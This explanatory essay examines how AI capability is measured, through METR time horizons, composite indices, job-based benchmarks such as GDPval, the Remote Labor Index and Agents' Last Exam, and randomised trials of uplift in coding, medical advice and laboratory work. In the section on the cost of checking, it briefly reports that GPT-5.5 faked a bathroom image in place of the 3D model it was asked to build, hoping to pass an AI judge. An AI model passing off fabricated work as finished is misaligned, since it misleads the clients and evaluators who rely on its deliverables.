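ln(P / (1 − P)) = b × ln(h) − b × ln(t)

The left side is the log-odds of success. On the right, the first term depends on the model's horizon and represents ability, while the second depends on the task's length and represents difficulty. If b is the same for every model, this is a Rasch model in which difficulty increases linearly with the logarithm of human task time.

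Nguyen and Fithian kept the same slope for every model but fitted the shape of that line to the data, using results from 26 models on METR's 228 tasks. To compare the two approaches, they divided the 79 families of similar tasks into five groups and predicted the results for each group from the other four. Their flexible version predicted better on all 12 measures they tried, although for most individual models the improvement could be due to chance.

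They found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, and rises in a nearly straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. A model's horizon could grow from 2 minutes to 30, nearly four doublings, with only a small gain in ability.

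This mainly affects models of the GPT-4 generation, which had horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of the new estimates for them fall outside METR's 95% intervals. It may also help explain why GPT-4's horizon fell by more than half when METR changed its tasks, because where the line is flat, a slight change in a model's estimated ability changes its horizon a lot. For the strongest models, the old and new curves almost coincide, so the finding gives no reason to doubt the horizons of several hours that METR reported in early 2026. Nguyen and Fithian also don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

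Their warning about longer tasks is more relevant now. The data they used covers tasks of up to about 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising in the same way beyond that. If tasks of 50 to 200 hours turned out to be about equally hard, horizons would rise sharply with little real progress. If difficulty rose steeply over that range instead, growth in horizons would appear to slow even though models kept improving at the same pace. METR would have to check each new set of tasks for these flat or steep ranges before concluding much from a change in the trend.

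Nguyen and Fithian then plotted the models' estimated abilities without converting them into human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. METR's chart therefore seems to track general ability on software tasks very well, but to show less precisely how long a task each model can do.

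### Tasks outside software

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can grade all of them. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at whether other kinds of work follow the same pattern. On science questions, mathematics contests and programming contests, the best models of mid-2025 had horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes, and horizons doubled every two to six months. On the computer-use tests OSWorld and WebArena, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. If horizons double every four months, that gap is a lag of about two years. The horizon for self-driving cars grew much more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year.

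The exponential trend therefore also appears on tasks other than METR's, but the horizon lengths are specific to METR's tasks. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. It also acknowledges that agents do worse on messy tasks and that their success rate drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole, as the maintainers did in its study of software patches.

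For some work, human time may be the wrong measure. A person needs an hour to watch an hour-long video, whether the question about it is easy or hard. When METR tried to apply its method to video questions, human time predicted model success poorly, and METR doubted that the time horizon made sense there. Nguyen and Fithian point to a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found a similarly weak relationship across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. If human time is a poor predictor of model success, a longer time horizon is not good evidence of greater ability.

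### Composite indices

A composite index uses the same statistical approach as METR's method, but without the human task times. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the approach behind it. Because such an index doesn't require data on how long people take, it can combine many existing benchmarks. However, Nguyen and Fithian note that its scores are harder to interpret.

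Item-response theory works for whole benchmarks in much the same way as for single questions. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

score = σ(a × (C − D))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ is the same as in the Rasch model, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores together.

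The main advantage is that two models don't need to have taken the same tests. Suppose a is 1 for three benchmarks with difficulties of 0, 2 and 4, and testers have tried an older model only on the two easier ones and a newer model only on the two harder ones:

| | Easy (D = 0) | Medium (D = 2) | Hard (D = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 73% | 27% | – |
| Newer model | – | 73% | 27% |

Both models average 50%, but on the medium benchmark, the older model's 27% corresponds to an ability of 1 and the newer model's 73% to an ability of 3. The formula also predicts the missing scores: 95% for the newer model on the easy benchmark and 5% for the older model on the hard one. Testers can check such predictions by leaving out scores they already know, as Kearns proposes.

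Adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty would not change any of the predicted scores, so an index needs a convention to fix its scale, much as the Celsius scale uses the freezing and boiling points of water.

An index also needs hard benchmarks. A model that scores nearly 100% on all of them could have almost any ability above their difficulty, just as METR's January tasks could not distinguish a horizon of 10 hours from one of 60. Faulty items make this worse. If 5% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong and a is 1, the formula gives a model that makes no mistakes an ability only 2.9 above the benchmark's difficulty, however capable it is.

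### What a single number hides

Two models with the same index can be good at different things. Suppose one scores 90% on a mathematics benchmark and 50% on an equally difficult tax benchmark, while the other scores 50% and 90%. An index made from these two benchmarks rates them equally, but an accountant should choose the second. Item-response models that estimate several abilities can represent this difference, but they no longer produce a single ranking.

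A single ability usually fits benchmark data well when the models range from very small to very large, as they did in Desai and colleagues' study. But a buyer is more likely to be choosing among five leading models with similar indices, and the differences that the index averages away may then matter more than the index.

The choice of benchmarks also affects how fast an index rises. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures of ability, concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have explicitly worked on these areas, where answers are easy to check automatically. Epoch AI didn't find this acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test in which models have no external tools, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. It warns that progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. An index that draws mainly on code and mathematics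 could therefore accelerate even if progress in other work did not speed up.

Claims about the speed of progress also depend on what a point on the scale means. In November 2026, METR estimated that scores on AECI, Anthropic's own measure, had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI had probably contributed much of the gain, but it had no decisive evidence of the cause.

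On an index built with the formula above, each extra unit of ability multiplies a model's odds on a given benchmark by the same factor, but it has no fixed relation to usefulness. Going from 50% to 73% on a tax benchmark is the same one-unit gain as going from 95% to 98%. The first gain might make little difference to a firm that still has to check every return, while the second might let it stop checking some of them. Progress that is "1.9 times as fast" on the index could therefore be much more or much less than 1.9 times as fast in practical terms.

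A high rank also does not mean that a model is good enough for a particular job. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the highest scores on the ECI. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested both and four other models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none of the six met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

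## Samples of paid professional work

GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The same model completes 42.6% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, which are drawn from professionals' own projects. Tests based on jobs are more relevant to employers, but scores vary widely from one test to another. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compared three of them in February 2026, when the top scores were 74%, 30% and 4%.

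### Choosing the tasks

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which OpenAI released in September 2025, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. It includes about five occupations per sector, chosen for having the highest total wages among those that consist mainly of computer work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on work they had done. Of these 1,320 tasks, 220 are public.

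The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, October 2025) is a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI. The team recruited 358 freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They added a few dozen projects from elsewhere and removed unsuitable ones, which left 240. The original work cost an average of $633 per project.

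A team led by the University of California, Berkeley, built *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, June 2026) by dividing computer-based work into 55 fields and asking more than 250 experts for projects that had taken them days or weeks. The paper reports 1,490 tasks, but 323 were still awaiting a final quality check, and only 150 are public.

At launch, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. It would have earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. Its share of the money was lower than its share of the projects because the projects it completed were cheaper than average. The Remote Labor Index calls its main result the "automation rate", but none of the scores in this section is an estimate of how much of the economy's work AI can do.

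Some benchmark builders also select or revise tasks based on how well AI does on them. The experts who wrote APEX-Agents, a test of banking, consulting and legal work, revised tasks to make them harder for models. By contrast, *JobBench* (2026), which favours occupations whose workers want more automation, kept a task only if agents in trial runs had, between them, met more than 90% of its grading criteria. This removes impossible tasks, but also tasks that people can do but no current agent can.

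The hardest level of Agents' Last Exam consists of tasks on which most agents score zero, so a very low pass rate there is partly due to how the tasks were selected. In the first version of the paper, GPT-5.5 running in Codex scored 8.6% on that level, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) reports. In a later revision, the same combination scored 0%.

### Materials and deliverables

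A GDPval task consists of a written request and, usually, some files. In one example, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quote for a client. The model receives a price list and must look up the relevant World Health Organization standards online and deliver a spreadsheet. Tasks take a professional about seven hours on average.

In the Remote Labor Index, the agent receives a client's brief and input files and must produce everything the client ordered. One project, which took a freelancer 60 hours, required a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five product animations, based on photographs. Projects took freelancers an average of 28.9 hours, although half took 11.5 hours or less.

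An agent taking Agents' Last Exam works on a virtual computer with professional software installed. It reads from one folder, saves its work in another, and cannot see the expert's reference solution. Each run has a five-hour limit, which 3.8% of runs reached.

### Graders and standards

GDPval's main results come from professionals in the relevant occupation, who see the request, the files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, and rank the deliverables. Each comparison takes over an hour. The figure usually reported is the share of comparisons in which the AI's work beats or ties with the human expert's. Graders could sometimes tell who did the work, because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. They also agree with one another only 71% of the time.

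In the Remote Labor Index, three evaluators compare the AI's work with a freelancer's. The AI succeeds if a majority decide that its work satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and that a "reasonable client" would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but if each accepts about 3% of projects, they would agree 94.2% of the time by chance. The researchers also rechecked every AI deliverable that the evaluators had accepted, which is more reassuring than the agreement rate. An evaluation takes only 11 minutes on average, which is enough to notice a missing animation but perhaps not a mistake deep in a spreadsheet.

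Agents' Last Exam uses code to grade 93% of its workflows (a workflow is a procedure that one or more tasks share). Most graders first check a condition the work must meet to earn any credit, such as whether a file opens without errors. They then award partial credit for how closely the work matches the reference. For deliverables such as rendered scenes, a language model answers narrow yes-or-no questions, and code turns the answers into a score. A task counts as passed only if it receives full credit.

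| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Agents' Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader | Professionals in the same occupation | Three evaluators | Mostly code |
| Standard for success | At least as good as an expert's work | At least as good as a freelancer's work, and acceptable to a client | Full credit against a hidden reference |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% | 26.2% |
| Latest best score | 74% (February 2026) | 15.8% (July 2026) | 45.9% (November 2026) |

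GPT-5.2 Pro scored 74% on GDPval, winning 60% of its comparisons and tying 14%. Because ties count toward the score, two equally good workers who tied 14% of the time would each win 43% of the comparisons and score 57%. GPT-5.2 Pro scored well above that, at least in the graders' opinion.

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1* covers newer models, comparing them with one another and giving them Elo ratings. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, ahead of Muse Wonder Full with 1857. On the usual Elo scale, a nine-point lead means that Opus 5.5 would win about 51% of comparisons between the two. The comparisons include no human work, so the ratings can't be converted into a success rate against professionals.

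News reports in June 2026 on a new Scale AI benchmark also mentioned the Remote Labor Index, then eight months old. In *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*, Dunham (2026) wrote that agents still completed less than 5% of projects and that the number had barely moved. That figure was out of date within weeks, when the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

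Better testing conditions may account for some of that rise. The first agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. The July runs allowed 24 hours and provided more than 30 applications, and a second agent criticised each draft as a demanding client would. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% in an earlier test, even with more time and software than the first agents had. The July conditions were much the same for all three models, although Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and the others $50, because its tokens cost more. Most of Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.5 is therefore probably real.

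Gemini 4 Carbon scored 45.9% on Agents' Last Exam, according to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 followed with 43.4% each, a difference of three tasks. This version has 122 tasks and the original public set had about 150, so better models don't account for all of the improvement since June.

Gemini 4 Carbon scores 77.4% with partial credit. Readers can easily confuse partial-credit scores with pass rates. LLM Reference's *Agents' Last Exam* lists a result of 75.8% from Google DeepMind, which is an average with partial credit. The choice of measure can also change how models rank. When both run in Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol passes one more task than MiniMax M3.1 Flash, but its partial-credit score is more than ten points lower.

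### One task under two grading rules

One task in Agents' Last Exam is to write out an orchestral recording as sheet music for 27 instruments. The agent must hand in a printable score, a MIDI file (which stores the notes for playback) and a screenshot of the notation software. If any of these is missing, it gets zero. Otherwise,

score = 0.3 × pitch + 0.3 × rhythm + 0.2 × dynamics + 0.1 × instruments + 0.1 × layout

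where each part is a number between 0 and 1. Claude Opus 4.7 scored zero on this task. It exported the MIDI file, but there was no confirmed score or screenshot.

Here are three imaginary attempts that are better, graded both by this rule and by a comparison like GDPval's, in which a musician chooses between the AI's score and a professional's:

| Attempt | Agents' Last Exam | Comparison with a professional |
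|---|---|---|
| Perfect music, but no screenshot | 0% | Wins or ties |
| Small errors throughout | 87.5%, not a pass | Depends on the professional |
| Perfect except for a clarinet part in the wrong key | 98.9%, not a pass | Loses, if the musician notices |

The second attempt scores 95% for pitch, 90% for rhythm, 70% for dynamics, 100% for instruments and 80% for layout. The third loses about one point because the calculation divides the 30 points for pitch equally among 27 parts.

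A client would hardly care about the screenshot, which is presumably there to show that the agent used the software. The wrong clarinet part would be obvious in the first rehearsal, yet it barely lowers the partial-credit score. The comparison is a more sensible way to judge both, provided the musician looks closely enough.

The result of comparing an AI's work with a professional's depends on the quality of the professional's work, so the same AI work could beat a careless professional's and lose to a careful one's. A comparison also has no minimum standard, so two unusable pieces of work could tie, and the tie would count as a success for the AI. The Remote Labor Index avoids this problem by having evaluators also judge whether a client would accept the work.

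How high the standard is set matters under any rule. Fortune (2026) reports a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that graded AI work from 1 to 9. In late 2025, AI reached 7, "minimally sufficient" and usable without edits, on about 65% of tasks. The chance of a 9, or "superior", never exceeded 50%. These results don't support Fortune's conclusion that AI is more likely to fail than succeed at jobs that require several steps, creativity or precision, because work can be usable without being superior, and professionals may also reach 9 less than half the time.

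### Why the same model gets such different scores

GPT-5 had a win rate of 39.0% on GDPval and completed 1.7% of projects in the Remote Labor Index. Grading is unlikely to explain most of this gap, since people compare the AI's work with a professional's in both tests, but the tasks are very different.

**Files and formats.** GDPval tasks mostly involve research and writing, and usually produce office documents. The Remote Labor Index has far more design, video, audio and 3D work, partly because evaluators must be able to judge the result in a web browser. When the index launched, agents did well at editing audio, making logos and writing code for interactive charts. But they also delivered eight-second videos instead of eight-minute ones, and pictures of a house whose appearance changed from one image to the next. Evaluators found corrupted files in 17.6% of deliverables and missing parts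 in 35.7%.

The available software matters too. The test computers in the Remote Labor Index run Linux, so agents must use free programs instead of Photoshop. On Agents' Last Exam, 34% of the public tasks call for graphical software, but agents often write scripts instead. In one task, Claude Opus 4.7 had to choose between two readers' markings on nine chest X-rays. It examined only a few of the images closely and relied on the markings' coordinates for the rest. Its files were in the right format, but it scored 0.33.

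Even tasks based on ordinary documents can be difficult for language models. Surge AI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scores 94.6% on GPQA Diamond, an exam in graduate-level science, but 30.7% on GDP.pdf, Surge AI's own set of 100 tasks that use documents such as loan agreements and hospital discharge summaries.

**Task length.** On GDPval, models win most often on tasks that take people under two hours, and less often as tasks get longer. In the Remote Labor Index, success doesn't fall as the time people need increases. Transcribing music is quick for a skilled professional but hard for a model, while some digital art that would take a person hours takes a model minutes. Length predicts difficulty reasonably well among similar tasks, but poorly across different kinds of work. The Center for AI Safety concluded that a time horizon would not describe these results well.

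GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give the agent what it needs and little else. APEX-Agents adds duplicate files, half-finished projects and documents about other clients, so the agent must also work out what is relevant. *ShellBench* (2026) reports that AutomationBench, a test of office workflows, includes misleading records.

To test the effect of context, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the GDPval task instructions to 42% of their length, removing details such as where to find particular data and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble identifying what the task required. GDPval scores therefore probably overstate how well a model would do on real requests, most of which come with less explanation.

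**Serious errors.** GDPval counts a report as a loss whether it is slightly less polished than the expert's or recommends fraud. When other experts examined GPT-5's losses, they most often rated its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. They rated about 29% of the losses bad or worse, including about 3% that would have been catastrophic in real use. In another 23%, they preferred GPT-5's work to the human's.

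At most 61% of GPT-5's deliverables lost to a professional's, so fewer than 2% of all its deliverables were catastrophic. That can still be too many, because if each one caused $20,000 of damage, the average damage would be about $370 per task, roughly the cost of having a professional do the work ($361). Professionals also make terrible mistakes, and a reviewer would catch some of the AI's, but a win rate doesn't measure which would cause more damage.

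### The cost of checking

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time a professional would save by trying the model first. Let M be the time the model takes, R the time needed to review its work, w the model's win rate and H the time the professional needs to do the task alone. If the professional redoes every task on which the model's work isn't good enough, the expected time is

M + R + (1 − w) × H

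For GPT-5, the model's time (M) is about 4.5 minutes, the review time (R) is 109 minutes, the professional's unaided time (H) is 404 minutes and the win rate (w) is 0.39. GPT-5 produces a deliverable 90 times as fast as a professional, but using it this way takes 360 minutes in total, which makes the professional only 1.12 times as fast. If the other figures stayed the same, a model with a win rate below 28% would waste more time than it saves, and one with a win rate of 74% would make the professional 1.85 times as fast.

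The formula slightly understates the time saved, because a professional could often correct a weak draft instead of starting again. It also assumes that the reviewer notices every serious mistake. If each deliverable still took 109 minutes to check, even a model that always succeeded would make the professional only about 3.6 times as fast.

Automatic checking would remove this limit, but it isn't yet reliable for such varied work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens deliverables in the proper software, and set its standard using results for older models. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and the 3D model it was supposed to show was a crude, untextured shape. Anyone could see this by opening the 3D file, but an AI judge that can't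 use the software well may miss it. The judge still ranked the models almost correctly, so it is more useful for comparing models than for deciding whether to accept their work.

### Work that doesn't fit in a folder

All three tests need tasks that someone can put in a folder, hand over once and grade afterwards. Much paid work changes along the way, because the client sees a first draft and wants something else, or her budget changes. The Remote Labor Index leaves out jobs that require a team, projects that require contact with the client, such as tutoring, and work that takes time to evaluate, such as improving a website's search ranking.

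GDPval excludes tasks that depend on confidential personal data, company-specific software, conversations with colleagues or a lot of unwritten knowledge. For example, an employee may know that the finance director dislikes pie charts, or that last year's sales figures include a customer who never paid. This knowledge isn't in the files, but a report can be useless without it.

Agents' Last Exam requires results that a program can check, which limits the kinds of tasks it can include. Its rules exclude "design a role-playing game with monsters" because there is no right answer, but allow a task to reproduce an existing game because a program can compare the copy with the original. Reproducing a game takes a lot of skill, but the model doesn't have to decide what would make the game fun.

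These tests also leave out responsibility for the work after it is delivered. An architect who delivers a bad floor plan may have to correct it at her own expense or face a lawsuit, while an agent in a test loses one point. Firms that use AI still need someone to take on this responsibility, and that person will usually want to check the work, even if the AI has a high score.

Brand and Burnham expect agents that improve on these tests to become more useful in practice, but more for delegating separate tasks than for replacing whole jobs. They compare the likely effect to that of coding agents on programming, where people spend less time writing code and more on planning and checking. That seems right for the tests they reviewed. Records of agents inside companies can help show whether agents can also handle the parts of the work missing from those tests.

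### How people would do in the same tests

People would also do worse under these conditions. A freelancer normally asks questions, shows the client a draft and works with familiar software. Someone taking Agents' Last Exam would get five hours for a project that originally took days or weeks, and would fail for omitting a screenshot. A low score may therefore reflect the conditions as well as the agent's ability.

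The comparison with human work is also uneven. In the Remote Labor Index, the freelancer who did the original project also supplied the brief and input files, and may have learned things from the client that the brief leaves out. The human work counts as 100% by definition, but a second freelancer of equal skill, working only from the brief and files, might well do worse than the original about half the time.

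This is a good reason not to read 15.8% as the share of freelance work that AI can do, but it doesn't explain every failure. Noticing that a file is corrupted or that a video is eight seconds long doesn't require talking to a client. Some of the conditions also favour the AI, because someone has already collected the files, removed the irrelevant ones and written down what the client wants.

To settle this, researchers would have to give the same folders to other professionals, with the same software and time limits, and have the same evaluators judge the work without knowing who did it. METR did something similar when it asked software maintainers to review both human and AI patches. If evaluators accepted 60% of the professionals' projects, Fable 5's 15.8% would be about 26% of the human rate. Fable 5 would then look considerably better than it does now, but still far behind the professionals.

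## Field experiments with people

Even a fair contest between an agent and a freelancer leaves out the way most people use models, which is as help with work they still do themselves. An accountant with a chatbot decides what to ask, how much of the client's folder to show it and whether to believe the answer. Her results depend on those choices as well as on the model, so a test of the model alone can't measure them. Researchers have to compare people who have a model with people who don't:

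uplift = average result with the model − average result without it

### What random assignment adds

Comparing users with non-users isn't enough to show that a tool makes people more productive. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that social scientists who had chosen to use coding agents produced more research than those who hadn't, but this may be because ambitious researchers are quicker to try new tools.

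In March 2026, Anthropic recruited researchers who had not yet adopted coding agents and gave 400 of them, picked at random, two months of Claude Code. Random selection makes the two groups alike on average in everything except access to the tool, so the tool is the cause of any difference in their results that is too large to be chance. After six months, the 400 had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers.

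Six months is a short time to finish a paper, so the benefit may come later. The trial also measures the effect of being offered Claude Code, which is weaker than the effect of using it. Among those offered it, 42% used AI for data analysis, compared with 35% of the control group, so the offer made no difference for most people. The disappointing half of the result is easier to believe because Anthropic sells Claude Code.

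### METR's trial with software developers

The best-known trial of this kind had only 16 participants. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects were mature and averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as bug fixes, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and could use AI on 136 of them. Most chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

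Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. Nobody had expected this. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the predictions and the result were:

| | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 80 |
| Measured time | 119 |

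The developers were decent judges of their work in general, and their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they misjudged the effect of AI, even after months of using it. This is a reason to be very suspicious of surveys in which people estimate how much time AI saves them.

Screen recordings suggest that with AI, the developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The slowdown was larger on the tasks they knew best. Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible causes and found evidence for five, but they call this part of the analysis speculative.

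The result conflicts less with tests of the models than it appears to. The best models of March 2025 had a time horizon of about an hour, measured by how long tasks take a newcomer, and a two-hour task for someone with five years on a project could take a newcomer most of a day. METR also found early signs that agents running alone could often write the core of a solution for these projects but left out tests and documentation. Someone still had to finish the work, and the maintainers who reviewed AI patches in METR's later study would have had to do the same.

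The 19% figure comes from people using early-2025 tools on code they knew extremely well, so it isn't an estimate of how late-2026 agents affect anyone's speed.

### Developers who won't work without AI

METR started a second experiment in August 2025, using newer AI tools and recruiting 47 new developers alongside 10 of the original ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports results from more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (the confidence interval runs from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

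Both intervals include zero effect. The change since the first trial is more convincing, because a swing from 19% slower to 18% faster would arise by chance only about 2% of the time if the two trials were independent.

METR considers even these figures unreliable, mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse.

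Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. With AI, six still take two hours each and the other four take half an hour each. AI cuts the total from 20 hours to 14, a saving of 30%. If the developer submits only the six that AI doesn't speed up, the experiment will show no saving. METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit.

This is probably right, but it depends on developers knowing which tasks AI speeds up, and the first trial gives reason to doubt their judgement. Developers may also want to use AI even when it isn't faster. Some in the first trial said that working with AI took less effort, and many kept using Cursor even though it had slowed them down. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the data as suggesting "material acceleration" from recent models. A speedup is plausible, but the experiment can't determine how large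 it is.

Measuring time has also become harder. A developer may start an agent on one task and work on another while it runs, which makes it unclear how many hours each task took. Some developers left some of the tasks on which they couldn't use AI unfinished, and one finished none of them.

### Medical advice from a chatbot

Members of the public who ask a model about a headache can't test its answer the way software developers can run its code. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios and asked them to imagine being the patient. Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and list the conditions they had considered.

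Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. Each participant was randomly assigned to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on what they knew.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They chose the right action about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs, which implies that the control group named one in a little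 under half of cases.

The conversations show two separate losses:

| | Model alone | Model mentions a relevant condition to the user | User lists one at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

The first loss, about 26 points on average, happened before the model had given a useful answer. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and only seven of those users added more later. The models made mistakes too. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to get emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

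The second loss was larger, at least 34 points, and came after the model had mentioned a right answer. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant, and users listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant. Users were therefore hardly better at picking the right suggestions than if they had chosen at random.

The scoring somewhat exaggerates this second loss. An answer counted as correct if it contained any relevant condition, so shortening the list lowered the score even when the user chose sensibly. The gap between the models alone and the people using them was only about 12 points or a little more on what to do next, the decision that matters most to a patient.

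Doctors also have trouble using models. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which doctors diagnosed only marginally better with a language model than without one. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the doctors using it.

### Whether simulated patients behave like real ones

The models' scores on exam questions were largely unrelated to how well people did using them in the trial. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions from MedQA, a medical benchmark, about the same conditions as the trial's scenarios. The models usually reached the pass mark of 60%. In several cases, however, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right.

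Simulated patients, the equivalent of τ-bench's simulated customers, did not match the real participants, even though they also had to hold a conversation. Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with a language model in place of each person. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right action in 57.3%, well above the real participants. They also varied far less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did.

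The researchers fitted a line predicting human accuracy from simulated accuracy to see whether the simulation at least identified the hard scenarios. A slope of 1 would mean that if simulated patients score 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, people are predicted to do so too. For the choice of action, the slopes were 0.33, 0.31 and 0.20 for the three models, with wide margins of error. For naming conditions, all three slopes were about zero or slightly negative.

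With ten scenarios per model, a moderate relationship could have gone unnoticed, but there is no sign here of one strong enough to justify replacing human participants with simulated ones. A simulation that withholds facts, as TaxLab's does, might work better, but its designers would still have to check that it withholds the facts real clients leave out.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models help beginners with physical work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted laboratory tasks without human guidance. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models of the time. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group anyone was in.

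Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast from 77 experts and superforecasters had been 27% for the group with models. Virologists, who know the work best, expected 40%.

The trial had nine successes in total, too few to show that models made no difference. Its 95% interval runs from a three-quarters cut in the success rate to a 2.6-fold increase. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and a gap that size would have been easy to detect. They would have needed about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%.

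The benefit was much clearer on questions that people can answer at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The difference between the two studies could be due to the manual skill that laboratory work requires, or to the models. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the trial's transcripts and found consequential mistakes in the models' advice that 2026 models no longer make. A repeat of the trial today might therefore have a different result.

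### Larger trials

A larger sample doesn't always give a more precise estimate. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines randomised trials of 4,867 developers at three companies. Using an older kind of AI tool, which suggests the next piece of code, raised the number of tasks a developer completed by an estimated 26%. This is the effect of using the tool, not of being offered it. The standard error is 10.3 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 46%, slightly wider than the interval in METR's first trial, which had 16 developers. METR could compare each developer's work with and without AI and adjust for how hard each task looked in advance, which probably explains much of its precision.

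The two results also measure different things. Becker and colleagues point out that people can complete more tasks by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Extra code may also be held up in review, as Chen and Stratton (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, a non-randomised study of 718 firms.

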